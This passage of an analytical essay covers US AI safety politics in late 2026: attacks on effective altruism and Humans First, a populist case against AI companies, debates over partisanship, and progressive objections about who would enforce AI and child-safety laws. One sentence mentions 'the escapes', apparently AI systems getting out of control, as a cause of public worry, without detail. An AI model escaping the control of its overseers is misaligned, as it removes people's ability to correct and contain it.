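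Leicht correctly predicted the attacks. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called Humans First a fake grassroots movement created by effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement whose donors fund much AI safety work. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration also attacked effective altruism. The first two articles are partisan, but Humans First did get its start from the Center for AI Safety, as one of its organisers acknowledged.

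There is less evidence that politicians stopped taking public concern seriously. Two days after the midterms, Trump's former press secretary Spicer (2026) argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that Republicans had lost ground on AI safety and should write the president's September accord into law. The escapes had given people a reason to worry that had nothing to do with donors, so the attacks might have done more damage in a quieter year.

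**Reputation.** OpenAI once locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist reportedly made a threat. Pause AI and Stop AI, the activist's reported group, both condemned violence, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after an actual attack, reaches the opposite conclusion to Leicht's, suggesting that safety advocates had raised the alarm without first building a coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. A few incidents are not enough evidence to tell which view is right.

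### AI safety as a fight over corporate power

On November 14, 2026, a former manager of Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, now an adviser to the Guardrails Alliance, called for a populist campaign. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) argues that any rule that substantially reduces existential risk will also reduce AI companies' profits, so companies, including Anthropic, will resist it whatever they say about safety. The adviser sees people who want laws on job losses, health benefits or chatbots in schools as natural allies, because those laws would cut into profits too. The adviser also expects the struggle to last decades and thinks the tactics of unions and the populist left suit it well.

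The argument explains why companies oppose strict bills, but a law that reduces profits doesn't necessarily reduce danger. A tax on AI companies, for example, would leave their models no less capable. Some safety rules may also cost a company little if its rivals have to obey them too, which is one reason Amodei asked for common standards. And hostility to corporations doesn't help decide what should happen if a government builds a dangerous model itself.

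Events in the three weeks after the essay are a limited test of the theory. The statement against Anthropic showed that criticism of one company can unite people who disagree about almost everything else. Anthropic's voluntary steps suggest that it was not resisting every restraint, although it can reverse them. The December permitting law fits the theory badly because the AFL-CIO sided with industry against environmental groups.

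Some critics share the suspicion of Anthropic without adopting left-wing populism. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that humanists should lead the opposition because effective altruists are too close to AI companies. Humans First's pledge treats Anthropic's money like any other AI company's, even though Public First spent some of it to help elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two frontier AI bills.

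A populist campaign led by Democrats could also make AI safety a partisan issue. garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, replies that partisan support doesn't hurt a cause that is already popular. For example, Trump retreated on tariffs under intense partisan criticism because the policy was unpopular. The post also recommends funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk. Its examples are hand-picked, and getting a president to drop an unpopular policy is easier than getting 60 senators to pass a new law. The argument will be tested in 2027, when Democrats will need Republican votes to pass any AI bill in the Senate.

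### Left-wing objections to the populist right

Spitfire News objected to the alliance because agreeing on a law does not settle who enforces it. Democrats may vote for a federal AI law, but the Trump administration would enforce it, and Governor Ron DeSantis's administration would enforce a Florida one. Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, had strongly implied that the bill would help keep information about transgender people from children. Progressives who support the bill to restrain technology companies could therefore help censor people they want to protect.

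Almost everyone at the New York town hall said they were worried about mass surveillance, but enforcing the Florida chatbot bill would probably require adults to prove their age by giving companies identity documents. Allen dismissed the criticism of age checks. Alexander McCoy, who directs the group's work with the left, defended having "weird bedfellows" in a fight against the industry.

The White House's June offer to trade such measures for preemption supports the objection. Progressives who had helped promote the Kids Online Safety Act would have got the federal age checks they feared and also lost state AI laws.

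The same objection applies to frontier safety. If Congress granted the power to block unsafe models proposed in the Senate draft, Trump's appointees would be the first to use it, and they could block a model because its developer had criticised the president. A company's right to sue offers some protection against this, but none against officials who approve a dangerous model because its developer is a political ally, since that developer would have no reason to go to court.
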